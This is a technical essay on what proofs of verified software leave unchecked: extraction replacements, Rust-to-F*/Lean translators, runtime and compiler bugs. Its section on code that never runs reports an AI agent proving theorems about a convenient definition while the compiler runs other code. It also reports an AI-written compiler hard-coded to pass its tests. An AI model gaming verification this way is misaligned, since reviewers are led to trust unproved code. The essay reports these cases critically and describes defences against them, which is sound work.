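The first command replaces nat with OCaml's `int`, O with 0, and S with the function `succ`. A Rocq program can pattern-match on whether a number is O or S of something, but an OCaml `int` has no such constructors, so the quoted function replaces the match. It runs one branch if n is 0 and otherwise runs the other branch on n − 1. The last command replaces addition, which would otherwise still count one step at a time. Rocq copies the quoted text straight into the output file. Filliâtre and Letouzey caution that extraction does not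 check this text at all, even for syntax errors.

In Lean, the attribute `implemented_by` makes the compiler call a different Lean function, and `extern` makes it call a function written outside Lean, usually in C. Lean's own library depends on such replacements. Its natural numbers have the same two constructors as Rocq's, but compiled programs use fast integer arithmetic with no fixed size limit. According to Lean's documentation, Lean doesn't check that an `implemented_by` replacement is equivalent to the original.

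Suppose the developers of the decoder move it to Lean and find that read4, the function that turns four bytes into a number, is too slow. They write a faster one and attach it:

```
def read4Fast (b : Bytes) : Nat := ...   -- written for speed

@[implemented_by read4Fast]
def read4 (b : Bytes) : Nat := ...       -- used in the proof
```

If read4Fast takes the bytes in the wrong order, the round-trip theorem and its proof still hold, because they are about read4. But the server runs read4Fast, so it reads the length of "hello" as 83,886,080 and throws the message away. In the first section, a bad specification led to the same wrong number. Here the specification and proof are correct, but the third of the five conditions fails.

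### When n + 1 is negative

The Rocq commands above contain a similar fault. On a 64-bit machine, an OCaml `int` has 63 bits and holds the numbers from −2⁶² to 2⁶² − 1. Rocq's nat has no largest number, and a short induction proves

∀ n. n < n + 1

Let n be the largest OCaml integer, 4,611,686,018,427,387,903. In binary, this is a 0 followed by 62 ones. Adding one gives a 1 followed by 62 zeros, which represents −4,611,686,018,427,387,904 in OCaml. In the extracted program, n + 1 is therefore less than n. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about nat.

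Counting to 2⁶² at a billion steps per second would take about 146 years, but a program can reach it with a single multiplication. For example, suppose an image format stores the width and height in four bytes each, and a verified core refuses any image of more than 100 million pixels. If an attacker sends a file with both fields set to 2³¹, the true product is 2⁶², and the definition in Rocq refuses the file. The extracted program computes −4,611,686,018,427,387,904, which is under the limit, and accepts it. The message decoder happens to be safe from this because it handles one length below 2³² and never multiplies.

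Rocq's *Library Coq.extraction.ExtrOcamlNatInt* contains this mapping, so a single import line replaces two types and 19 functions. It opens with a disclaimer that using it for efficient certified programs is "definitively *not* a good idea", and it recommends the mapping mainly for testing and prototypes. For serious work it recommends Rocq's binary numbers or integers of unlimited size. Developers who want machine integers anyway can try to prove that every intermediate result stays below 2⁶². For the image format, attempting that proof would reveal that some results can reach or exceed this limit.

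Real numbers have no exact counterpart in OCaml. *A Formally Certified End-to-End Implementation of Shor's Factorization Algorithm* (2022) maps Rocq's real numbers to OCaml's floating-point numbers, in which 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The developers acknowledge that the two kinds of number have different properties. They saw no resulting errors in their tests, but the theorem doesn't cover rounding.

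Hand-written code can also implement a function that has no definition in Rocq. A developer declares the function as an axiom, perhaps with an assumption about its results, and supplies the OCaml code at extraction. In an example from *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, the assumption is that f returns at least 3, but the OCaml code returns 0. Rocq then proves that a test always gives "true", but the program prints "false". In another example, the OCaml function is a counter, so two calls return different numbers although Rocq proves that they return the same one. This is the same purity mismatch that made assumes_pure crash.

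### Lean's string-slicing function

According to its reference manual, Lean also has two versions of strings, a logical model for proofs and an optimised representation for compiled code. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described a case in which the two did not match. Its researchers found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review skill.

The function `String.Pos.Raw.extract` takes a string and two positions and returns the part between them. If a caller asks for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string because the string has no byte there, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

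Trail of Bits used native evaluation to turn this into a proof of a false statement. In native evaluation, the kernel accepts the result of running compiled code. Let s be "a truly marvelous proof" and let e be the slice of s at the enormous position.

1. Lean's ordinary evaluator works through the logical definition and proves that e is the empty string.
2. Native evaluation runs the compiled code and concludes that e equals s.
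3. The empty string therefore equals s, which is a contradiction.
4. From the contradiction, Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks.

The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. With such positions, the compiled function could also keep using memory that the program had already released. A Lean developer proposed a fix for this memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and it was merged roughly three hours after the report. The mismatch in results took five days to fix. Version 4.34.0, which the Lean Language Reference dates to 14 September, includes both fixes.

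cmlsharp (2025) reported an earlier mismatch in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*. The example added up the array [1, 2, 3] with an instruction to stop at position 5, beyond the end. The logical definition treated 5 as 3 and gave 6, while the replacement returned the starting value, 0. A developer posted a fix within about an hour. By the next morning Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had found that the fixed version crashed for certain other out-of-range positions. Functions like this one are among the most heavily used in Lean, but years of use had evidently not covered their edge cases.

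### What the axiom listing does and doesn't reveal

The fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to expose because its axiom listing contains not only the three standard axioms but also `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which shows that the proof relied on native evaluation.

Many proofs with this entry are honest. Ye and colleagues accept only the three standard axioms in their Vero benchmark, and they rejected 368 results for using others, mostly through native evaluation. In one, GPT-5.5 had proved a true statement about the Base58 alphabet by having the compiled code try all 58 characters. Native evaluation can be orders of magnitude faster than the kernel, and some large computations have no practical alternative. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists among its trust assumptions two tactics that use it. According to Lean's manual,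 native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside an honest, well-tested tactic, where the extra trusted code is fixed and people have vetted it. Unrestricted use is riskier because an author can choose which code runs.

For small computations, it's better to avoid native evaluation. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) presents an AI agent that looks for an ordinary proof of each statement previously proved with native evaluation. The agent eventually succeeded on all the proofs tried, which came from two AI provers. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, doesn't allow native evaluation.

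A theorem about an ordinary compiled program leaves no such trace. Suppose a developer using Lean 4.33.1 writes a program that prints the slice e, and proves through the kernel that e is the empty string. The axiom listing shows no axioms beyond the standard ones, because the proof never ran any compiled code. When compiled, however, the program prints "a truly marvelous proof". The `implemented_by` attribute is an instruction to the compiler and, according to Lean's documentation, has no effect on the kernel or on type checking, except through tactics that run native code. The listing doesn't reveal the replacement because it includes only axioms the proof depends on.

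So the warning does not appear where people who verify software need it. Mathematicians who avoid native evaluation can ignore replacements, since no compiled code enters their proofs. But a developer who runs a verified program depends on every replacement the program reaches, and a clean axiom listing does not cover any of them. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists agreement between replacements and the logical model among the things users of compiled programs have to trust.

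### When the proof is about code that never runs

The replacements described so far were meant to compute the same thing faster. An AI agent that has to deliver both code and proof could also use a replacement to make its proofs easier, by proving its theorems about a convenient definition and having the compiler run different code.

Ye and colleagues found this in a shortest-path repository while building Vero. The proved definition satisfied the specification trivially, and the compiled program ran an ordinary algorithm that no theorem covered. The proof was valid and used no unusual axioms, so the axiom listing was clean. The program gave the same output as the reference code on 20,440 generated graphs, so it would also have passed differential testing.

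The algorithm may well have been correct, but only the tests supported that, and a reader of the submission would have thought it had been proved. Stronger specifications wouldn't have helped, because the agent could have proved those about the unused definition too. Vero's grader therefore screens submissions for definitions whose executed code differs from their logical meaning. If it finds `implemented_by` in a code file that agents may edit, it fails the entire run.

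### Proving, testing, listing and forbidding replacements

The best remedy is to prove that the replacement equals the definition. Lean's `csimp` attribute works like `implemented_by` but requires a theorem that the two functions are equal, which the kernel checks. Wang and colleagues used `csimp` when they ported the CompCert compiler to Lean. Their first version was too slow on some programs to complete practical validation runs. One step copied an entire large array because it read from the old version after updating it. AI agents rewrote the step to read first, and the kernel checked a proof that the new version equals the old one. The ported compiler got faster, and the team had nothing new to trust beyond Lean's compiler.

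The equality proof for a `csimp` replacement can rest on a bad axiom that won't appear in the list of axioms for a theorem about the program, so an auditor has to list the axioms of each `csimp` theorem separately. `csimp` also rejects unsafe implementations, such as those that compare memory addresses. Some replacements equal their definitions only under an assumption that Lean can't prove, for example that every array fits in the machine's address range. *Hybrid of `csimp` and `implemented_by`* (cmlsharp, 2025) describes stating the assumption once and proving the equality from it. Reviewers then have to judge that assumption instead of a whole function.

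If proving the hand-written code equal to the verified definition is impractical, the verified core can sometimes check each answer the code produces. CompCert's register allocator, which decides which variables go in the processor's registers, is unverified code. A verified validator inspects every allocation, and compilation fails if the allocation is wrong. This works well for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find, which is not true of addition.

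Otherwise the developers can run the definition and the replacement on the same inputs and compare the results. Random inputs of ordinary size would have missed the integer overflow and the slicing error, which appear only with enormous numbers. Small tests could have caught the array error, but only if they included stop positions past the end of the array. The tests should concentrate on empty inputs, positions just past the end and far beyond it, and numbers around 2³¹, 2³², 2⁶² and 2⁶⁴. The definition can't run on some of these, because no machine can store 2⁶² as a chain of S's. For those inputs, the developers have to compare the replacement with an established library for integers of unlimited size and trust that the library agrees with the definition.

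All of this requires a complete list of the replacements. For Rocq, someone can search the source, including imported files, for the extraction commands. Making the list is harder in Lean. In *Trusting native_decide*, a post on Lean's forum, Voss (2025) asked how people could trust native evaluation without verifying the whole compiler. Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, replied that it might be enough to ban `implemented_by` and `extern`, or allow only approved uses, and to track the axioms behind `csimp` proofs. But he warned that this is largely impossible after compilation, because Lean's compiled files contain the resulting code but no record of how the compiler produced it. The list therefore has to come from the source or from a tool that runs during the build.

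Banning all such replacements isn't practical, because Lean's own numbers, strings and arrays need them to run at a reasonable speed. A project can accept the ones in a fixed version of the standard library, review any that its own developers add, and reject every new one from an AI agent. An agent that needs a faster function can still use `csimp`, which requires a proof that the faster function equals the original.

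## When the proof is about a translated model of the code

Extraction produces a program from a proved definition. Much existing software is already written in Rust or Python, and its developers don't want to rewrite it in Rocq. Instead, a tool translates the source code into the language of a proof assistant, and people or AI agents prove theorems about the translation, which is called the model. The ordinary compiler still compiles the original source. The translator replaces extraction in the TCB, and the third of the five conditions becomes that the model behaves as the source code does.

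Errors in a translator are harder to notice than errors in extraction, which make the running decoder misbehave and so may show up in tests. A translator error leaves the running program unchanged. No test of that program can show that the theorem describes a different one, so the model has to be tested as well.

### From Rust to F\* with hax

The company Cryspen and Aarhus University develop hax, which translates Rust into F\*, Rocq, Lean and other languages. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues, in *hax*, describe three stages:

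1. A frontend plugs into the Rust compiler and exports the program after type checking. At this stage, the compiler has expanded macros and filled in all the types, but the program still looks much like the source.
2. An engine rewrites the program in phases, each of which removes features that the target language lacks, such as mutable variables, references, loops or early returns. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* counts 35 phases.
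3. A backend prints the result in F\*.

An invented function that adds up the bytes of a message shows the effect:

```
fn checksum(m: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    let mut total: u32 = 0;
    for i in 0..m.len() {
        total = total + m[i] as u32;
    }
    total
}
```

With a loop invariant from the developer, the F\* model looks roughly like this:

```
let checksum m =
  fold_range 0 (length m)
    (fun total i -> total <= 255 * i)   (* invariant *)
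    0
    (fun total i -> total +! m.[i])
```

The mutable variable has become a value that each loop iteration passes to the next. The operator `+!` is addition with a proof obligation, so F\* accepts it only if Z3 can show that the sum fits in 32 bits. A message of 16,843,009 bytes, all equal to 255, adds up to exactly 2³² − 1, so a longer message could overflow. F\* therefore rejects the function until the developer adds a precondition limiting m to that length.

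Programs also call Rust's libraries, and the core library alone has about 60,000 lines. hax replaces library functions with simpler models. For some operations, the F\* library has only an axiom that declares a name and a type, with no information about the result. Symbolic Software counted 113 such operations, about 19 percent of the integer model.

No theorem connects the model to the Rust program. The engine's types ensure that its phases fit together, for example that no loops remain after the phase that removes them, but they don't ensure that a phase preserves the program's meaning. Bhargavan and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a formal guarantee, which would require a formal account of Rust and of every target language. Instead, they translate a program's tests along with the program, run both versions of the tests, and compare the results.

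### Kobeissi's five examples

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, published in April, looked for places where the Rust program and the F\* model part ways. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software and had already reported vulnerabilities in Cryspen's library libcrux. An example counted only if it met four conditions:

- The code compiles as ordinary Rust.
- hax translates it without errors or warnings.
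- The model differs from the deployed code in a way that matters for security.
- Functional tests, such as signing a message and checking the signature, all pass.

Kobeissi sorts the gaps into three classes: translation steps that distort the meaning, operations whose axioms don't describe their results, and annotations that let a developer insert unproved facts. Five examples from cryptography illustrate them.

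| Example | Gap | Bug in the Rust code | Full F\* check | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | The loop has an impossible proof obligation | None | Fails | A different default, which is a one-line change |
| ML-KEM arithmetic | Overflow panics in the model but wraps in release builds | None within the precondition | Passes | An option to model release builds |
| Ed25519 key preparation | A false `assume!` | Yes | Passes | A consistency check on assumptions |
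| ML-KEM sampling | A loop with an early return has no definition in the model | None | Fails | A definition |
| ChaCha20 encryption | Bit rotation has no definition in the model | None | Passes | A definition |

Only the Ed25519 code contains a bug. It sets a bit of the secret key that it should clear, and the next line uses `assume!` to assume that the bit is clear. The Rust compiler ignores that line, but in F\* it contradicts the code above it, so every later claim in the function can be proved. The remedy in the table would catch this contradiction, but not a false assumption that is consistent with everything else Z3 is given.

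The ChaCha20 code is correct. It rotates words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, but F\* would also accept 15, 11, 7 and 6, because the model specifies only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number. Running the code against the published ChaCha20 test values would immediately reveal the wrong amounts.

### The signing loop

ML-DSA is a standard for digital signatures that is meant to withstand quantum computers. To sign a message, a program picks a random mask y and computes

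z = y + c·s₁

where s₁ is part of the secret key and c is a public value computed for each signature. The mask comes from a limited range, so a z near the edge of that range gives away something about s₁. The signer has to discard such values and try again. According to Symbolic Software, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures if the signer left out this step.

F\* accepts a loop only with a proof that it ends. The developer supplies a measure μ, a natural number that shrinks on every pass, and F\* checks that each pass from state a to state a′ satisfies

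μ(a′) < μ(a)

If the developer supplies none, hax uses μ = 0, and the obligation becomes 0 < 0. No loop can satisfy this, so F\* can't prove anything about the signing loop, whether it is right or wrong. Kobeissi also tried inverting the loop's condition, so that the program returned the first z that it should have discarded. The model had the same shape and the same impossible obligation. (Tests would catch this version, since other people's software would reject some of its signatures.)

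How much this matters depends on how a project runs F\*. In a full check, the example fails. Symbolic Software attributes the failure to an unrelated limitation of F\*, but the zero measure is enough to cause one. Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025) explains the resulting error for a simple loop and tells readers to add a measure. So a developer who runs the full check gets an error message rather than false reassurance.

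People can switch the check off, which is dangerous. Symbolic Software reports that projects put modules with such loops on a list that F\* accepts without full verification. The output doesn't always show this. In Cryspen's tutorial, a run with the flag `--lax`, which skips the proofs, ends with the same message as a full run, "All verification conditions discharged successfully". The tutorial's build cache also keeps the lax results after the user removes the flag, so Cryspen advises deleting the cache first.

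Changing the default wouldn't prove the signing loop correct either. The number of retries depends on chance, so nothing in the loop is certain to shrink. Developers could limit the number of attempts, return an error when none are left, and use the number left as the measure.

### Arithmetic that wraps in release builds

Rust programs normally panic on integer overflow in debug builds, which developers use for testing. In release builds, which users get, the result silently wraps around. hax models the debug behaviour. If an unverified caller passes `checksum` an input one byte longer than its precondition allows, with every byte equal to 255, a debug build panics and a release build returns 254.

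Kobeissi's example is Barrett reduction, a fast way to compute remainders in ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys. Bhargavan and colleagues print a version that takes a 32-bit number and should return a number between −3,329 and 3,329 with the same remainder on division by 3,329. Its precondition limits the input to the range from −2²⁶ to 2²⁶, about 67 million either way. The smallest positive input that overflows is far outside it, at 2,147,468,668:

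1. The function multiplies 645,084 by 3,329. The product, 2,147,484,636, is 989 more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold.
2. A debug build panics here. In a release build the product wraps to −2,147,482,660.
3. The release build subtracts this from the input, wraps again, and returns −15,968.

So the caller gets a number well outside the promised range, with no warning. Symbolic Software points out that this can corrupt the later steps of ML-KEM and break its security.

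But a debug build doesn't reliably detect a broken precondition either. For an input of 2,147,468,667, one less than before, nothing overflows and both builds return −12,640, which is also out of range. F\* protects the program by making every verified caller prove the precondition. An overflow can therefore occur, and the two builds can differ, only when unverified code calls the function, just as unverified OCaml code could call `lookup` with a position past the end of the list. Symbolic Software says that some callers do skip the necessary reductions in practice.

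The proposed option to model wrapping would describe release builds accurately, but F\* would then no longer require a proof that sums stay in range, which is one of the most useful things about hax. Developers can also compile release builds with overflow checks on, which makes the program somewhat slower but ensures that it panics where the model does.

Symbolic Software agrees that hax provides real verification for loops over a fixed range, arithmetic with explicit bounds, and arrays with indices known in advance. Much cryptographic code has this form, though the retry loops in ML-DSA and ML-KEM don't. Postconditions are also checked, and F\* rejected functions Symbolic Software wrote that violated theirs.

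### What Cryspen has changed since

Cryspen's general reply to Kobeissi, which a later section covers, came in February, before the study of hax. Cryspen's *Core-models* comes closest to answering the study. It doesn't mention the study, but it names three trusted parts of hax: the models of Rust's libraries, a small set of hand-written primitives, and the translation.

Cryspen now writes most library models in Rust, so ordinary tools can test them against the real library. The tests have to reach every line of the models, with a few justified exceptions, and once a week a program inserts small faults to check whether the tests catch them. These tests compare Rust with Rust and can't detect a translation error, so a second set translates library calls with known results into Lean and evaluates them there. F\* doesn't have this second kind of test yet. Cryspen has started on 35 of the 55 core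 modules, and the models cover only about 20 percent of the items in those 35.

Some of the gaps have closed. The May issue of Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) lists a concrete definition of left rotation in F\*, which lets Z3 distinguish a rotation by 16 bits from one by 15. Neither that list nor the July issue mentions a new default for loops.

Two gaps in hax need a different design. hax removes references early, and it leaves out the clean-up code that Rust runs when a variable goes out of use, which cryptographic programs use to wipe keys from memory. The Rust compiler inserts that code only after the stage that hax reads. Symbolic Software concludes that the translator would have to start from a later stage, as the tool Aeneas does. Cryspen has since built a new Lean backend on Aeneas, while F\* still uses the old engine (*hax 0.4*, 2026).

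### Aeneas and the rewritten function

Aeneas works from the Rust compiler's mid-level representation, which breaks control flow into simple steps. A companion tool, Charon, reads this representation, and Aeneas translates each Rust function into a Lean function with three possible outcomes: `ok` with a value, `fail` for a panic, and `div` for a run that never ends. Aeneas relies on Rust's rules about which code may modify which data, so proofs don't have to deal with memory.

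The third outcome avoids the problem with the signing loop. A loop becomes a recursive Lean function, which needs no measure because it is allowed to run forever. For a function that computes the greatest common divisor, Cryspen's 2025 tutorial states termination and freedom from panics as

∀ a b. ∃ y. euclid(a, b) = ok y

The proof needs a measure. If a developer hasn't found one, the proof is unfinished, but the model doesn't make it impossible to complete. Overflow is still a `fail` in Lean but wraps in a release build, so callers have to respect preconditions here too.

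The tutorial also shows how a tool's limits can change the code. At the time, hax couldn't translate a loop that exits from the middle, so Cryspen restructured a second function in several steps, arguing informally that each step preserved its behaviour. Aeneas could translate the original function, but its library lacked an operation that counts trailing zeros, and the finished Lean proof used `sorry` for that operation and for several facts about it.

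Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, had to go further. In a project for the Ethereum Foundation, they used Aeneas and hax on parts of Plonky3, a Rust library for proofs that a computation was done correctly. One part, `fold_matrix`, repeatedly halves the size of a polynomial. Any polynomial f splits into even and odd powers, f(x) = g(x²) + x·h(x²), and one fold with a random number β replaces f by g + β·h. From the two values f(x) and f(−x), the program can compute the new polynomial at x²:

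g(x²) + β·h(x²) = (f(x) + f(−x) + β·(f(x) − f(−x))·x⁻¹)·2⁻¹

All of this arithmetic is modulo a prime p. Klaus and colleagues proved in Lean that a Rust function computes this value, and that none of its 13 checked operations overflows if p² < 2⁶⁴ and all inputs are below p.

They proved this about a function called `fold_step`, which Plonky3 doesn't run. The production function, `fold_matrix`, works for many kinds of number, which Aeneas couldn't handle, so they wrote a simpler version for 64-bit integers only. They describe it as semantically equivalent to the production code but report no proof of that. The theorem would still hold if `fold_matrix` had a bug in its arithmetic or in how it selects pairs of values. To strengthen the link between the proof and the production code, a team could run both functions on the same inputs and compare the results, or replace the arithmetic in `fold_matrix`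 with calls to the verified function.

The Lean kernel rechecks the proofs, including those written by AI, but it can't check whether the model produced by Charon, Aeneas or hax matches the Rust code. Klaus and colleagues call this recheck the trust boundary of their method, which is right for the proofs but not for the model.

Their account of the AI provers also needs careful reading. For a function that decides how far each round folds, the results table lists six theorems as proved by the AI provers. According to the text, the AI prover Aleph closed two of them, one of which covers only rounds with no further input to merge, and the other four still contained `sorry` in May. They found that AI handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well but left loop invariants and the choice of axioms to people. That division of labour is already out of date, given what agents did for the xv6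 kernel in the same year.

### When the model and the patch are separate

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, published in September, did without a translator for the code that runs. They took 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. For each bug, AI agents wrote a specification, a corrected implementation in a language that a verifier can handle, and a proof. The program that runs contains a separate Python patch. The central claim is

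I meets S, assuming A, and P is equivalent to I → P passes the hidden tests

Here, I is the verified implementation, S is the specification, A is a set of axioms about existing functions that the new code calls, and P is the patch. Ma and colleagues assume that P and I are equivalent, and they state that the overall claim "is not a proof".

One bug made the plotting library matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms. The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point. The verified implementation is a Lean loop that widens the box as it goes through the points, using exact fractions as coordinates. matplotlib uses floating-point numbers, which include a "not a number" value that is neither smaller nor larger than anything. Lean's fractions have no such value, so the theorem doesn't cover data that contains it.

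To check that their verified reference solutions match the real code, Ma and colleagues ran an executable copy of each verified implementation and the real patched function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. One of their three verifiers, Nagini, works on Python, so its copy is the verified code without the annotations. The other two are based on Lean, so an agent had to translate the implementation back into Python, a step Ma and colleagues call the weakest link. If the inputs are independent and the two functions agree on all of them, one can be 95 percent confident that they differ on fewer than about 1 in 33,000 inputs generated the same way. This is good evidence about ordinary inputs but very little about rare ones, such as those that trigger the overflow in Barrett reduction.

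An AI auditor also compared each reference implementation with its patch step by step. Every step had to copy the patch exactly, replace a type with one the verifier supports, or replace a call to an unchanged function with an axiom. The matplotlib example replaces a type with fractions, so this check permits the step that loses the special value.

When Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, the model wrote its own implementation and patch, and three AI judges voted on whether the two made the same change. The judges accepted 99.3 percent of the pairs written from a correct specification, but they may have missed some differences. A more adversarial check covered 425 patches that were written without any specification and passed every hidden test. For 134 of them, an AI auditor found an input on which the patch behaved differently from the correct one.

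A model can also represent part of the patch correctly and omit the rest. When the agent had to write the specification itself, only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was omitting some of the functions that the fix had to change. The verifier can still accept such a model, and then only the tests check the missing functions.

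## The compiler, the runtime and what source-level proofs cannot see

The processor does not run the extracted code, translated model or source text that developers prove theorems about. If the decoder is C code, the compiler turns it into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, and the assembler turns that into bytes. The linker joins those bytes to the runtime and the system libraries. The operating system then loads the result into memory, and the processor carries out the instructions. The fourth of the five conditions is that the program keeps its meaning through all these steps.

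*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, separates trusted parts with a formal model, such as a processor, from those without one, such as a linker or an operating system. Engineers can at least test a processor model against the chip. Lean's runtime is C++ code with no such model, and in April 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug.

### A verified zlib under attack

A great many programs use the library zlib to compress and decompress data. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, AI rewrote zlib in Lean with little human guidance, in a project called lean-zip. The AI ran the original library's tests on the new version, then proved a round trip like the decoder's. The first theorem covered inputs under a gigabyte, a limit that came only from how the AI had built the proof. In a later version, shown by Lean, the caller sets a maximum output size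 instead.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library, then gave the remaining Lean code to a Claude agent. Gopinathan didn't tell the agent that the code had proofs, because of a worry that it might give up early if it knew.

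The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and the unpacking of ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 files modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib. Some builds included sanitizers, checks that a compiler inserts to catch memory errors and undefined behaviour. After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found four inputs that caused crashes. Gopinathan reports two bugs, both outside the code that the theorems cover.

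One was in the archive parser, which had no theorems even before Gopinathan removed the others. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. The parser passed that number to the function that reads from disk without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program by making it request more memory than the machine had. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the recorded size first.

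The other bug was in the runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. To hold n bytes, the runtime allocates a block with a 24-byte header followed by the data, and it computes the size of the block in 64-bit arithmetic. The largest n that a ZIP header can state is 2⁶⁴ − 1, which gives

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

So the runtime requests 23 bytes, one too few even for the header. It then calls the C library to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into the space after the header, and the file's contents overwrite memory that belongs to something else. The addition wraps only for the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ possible lengths, so a random length would almost never trigger the bug, but a field with every bit set is an obvious value for a fuzzer or an attacker to try.

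Other runtimes have had similar faults. GHC's *integer overflow in allocate()* reports one in the runtime of the main Haskell compiler. The runtime multiplies a count of 8-byte words by 8, and the result overflows when the count is 2⁶¹ or more. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-669BEQ2W* (2026) describes another in a WebAssembly runtime. An AI model found it by analysing the code, and nobody had yet reproduced it in a running program.

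Lean (2026) fixed its bug in version 4.28.1, dated 14 April. The runtime now checks for overflow when it computes the size of a block, and produces an out-of-memory error if it finds one. This protects memory, but a tiny file can still stop a program, such as a server, that passes on lengths without checking them.

Gopinathan considers the absence of memory errors in the verified code the more remarkable result. It is good evidence about Lean's compiler, since the sanitizers checked the C code it generated. It is weaker evidence about the value of the theorems, because Lean protects array accesses in any ordinary program, even one without a correctness theorem. The round-trip theorem also doesn't cover files that the compressor never wrote, which include nearly all the altered ones, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect wrong output.

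*Keel* (2026) describes a second campaign, which fuzzed a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel. The developers ran it alongside an existing unverified checker on about 64 million altered proof certificates. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the fuzzing exposed at least five bugs in the other one. The developers point out that fuzzing can't add to a proof but "tests what the proof trusts", in this case the assumption that the compiled C code behaves as their model of C predicts.

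### Was the title fair?

Many readers objected to Gopinathan's title. It suggests that Lean accepted a false proof, or that the proved functions contained a mistake, and neither was true. After the runtime fix, the same theorem holds with the same proof. One critic compared the title to announcing that a test suite had found no bugs in a program and then reporting a bug in a file that the suite doesn't test.

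Defenders replied that users run the whole program, including its runtime. If somebody steals your money through a buffer overflow, knowing that the overflow was in the runtime is little comfort, especially if the developers advertised the software as verified. Some critics also doubted that anyone runs compiled Lean in production. SampCert was offered as a counterexample, but that library avoids Lean's compiler.

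The title is misleading, because the theorems proved in Lean cover certain functions, and "this program" includes a parser with no theorems. But Lean's description of the project had been just as loose: an AI converted zlib and "proved the code correct". The bugs matter to anyone who took that to mean the whole program.

### How often compilers get it wrong

A runtime bug affects programs that use the faulty function, while a compiler bug can change the meaning of code already proved correct. The classic evidence is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). It presents Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its variables. Csmith compiles each program with several compilers and compares the checksums. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually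 shows which. The difficult part was generating programs with only one correct result, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year study that reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 was greater than 255. Developers sometimes turn off optimisation to be safe, but 11 of the wrong-code bugs, two in GCC and nine in LLVM, appeared with it off.

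Wrong-code bugs still turn up regularly. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 in the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that hold money on a blockchain. Eight had reached production code and received a severity rating. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM in 72 hours, but the bugs it describes are mostly failures of the compiler itself. Those are less of a problem for verified software, since a compiler that crashes doesn't produce a wrong program.

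Attackers can also exploit compiler bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies virtual machines that produce a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. If the compiler has changed the program, the machine proves the correct execution of the wrong one. The study collected known wrong-code bugs, starting from 46 closed reports for the Rust compiler, and examined how an attacker could submit a harmless-looking patch that one of these bugs would change during compilation. Neither a human reviewer nor a verifier would find anything wrong in the source. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the same point about bugs in Dafny's code generator.

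AI-written compilers are a new concern. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but it contains values hard-coded to satisfy its tests.

Without a verified compiler, a team can build its program with two unrelated compilers and compare their outputs on the same inputs. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. Regehr, in *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, suggests checking that an unoptimised build from one compiler is equivalent to an optimised build from another. Proving this for machine code is hard.

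Verification can also depend on the exact build. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) presents a tool that verifies C code by analysing the output of the Clang compiler. A different version of Clang or different flags could in principle change what the program does, and users of the tool must make sure that this doesn't happen.

### What CompCert's proof removed

CompCert, the verified C compiler mentioned earlier, is written mostly in Rocq. Write S for a source program and A for the assembly program that CompCert produces from it. The theorem is roughly

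compile(S) = A, and S has no undefined behaviour → every behaviour of A is a behaviour of S

A "behaviour" here is the sequence of calls the program makes to the outside world and how it ends. If CompCert fails to produce a program, the theorem guarantees nothing. A reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify* reports that after CompCert gained 64-bit integers, Csmith found missing cases that made the back end stop with an internal error.

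Csmith also found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the unproved front end that prepares C programs for the proved part. One affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they found no optimiser bugs.

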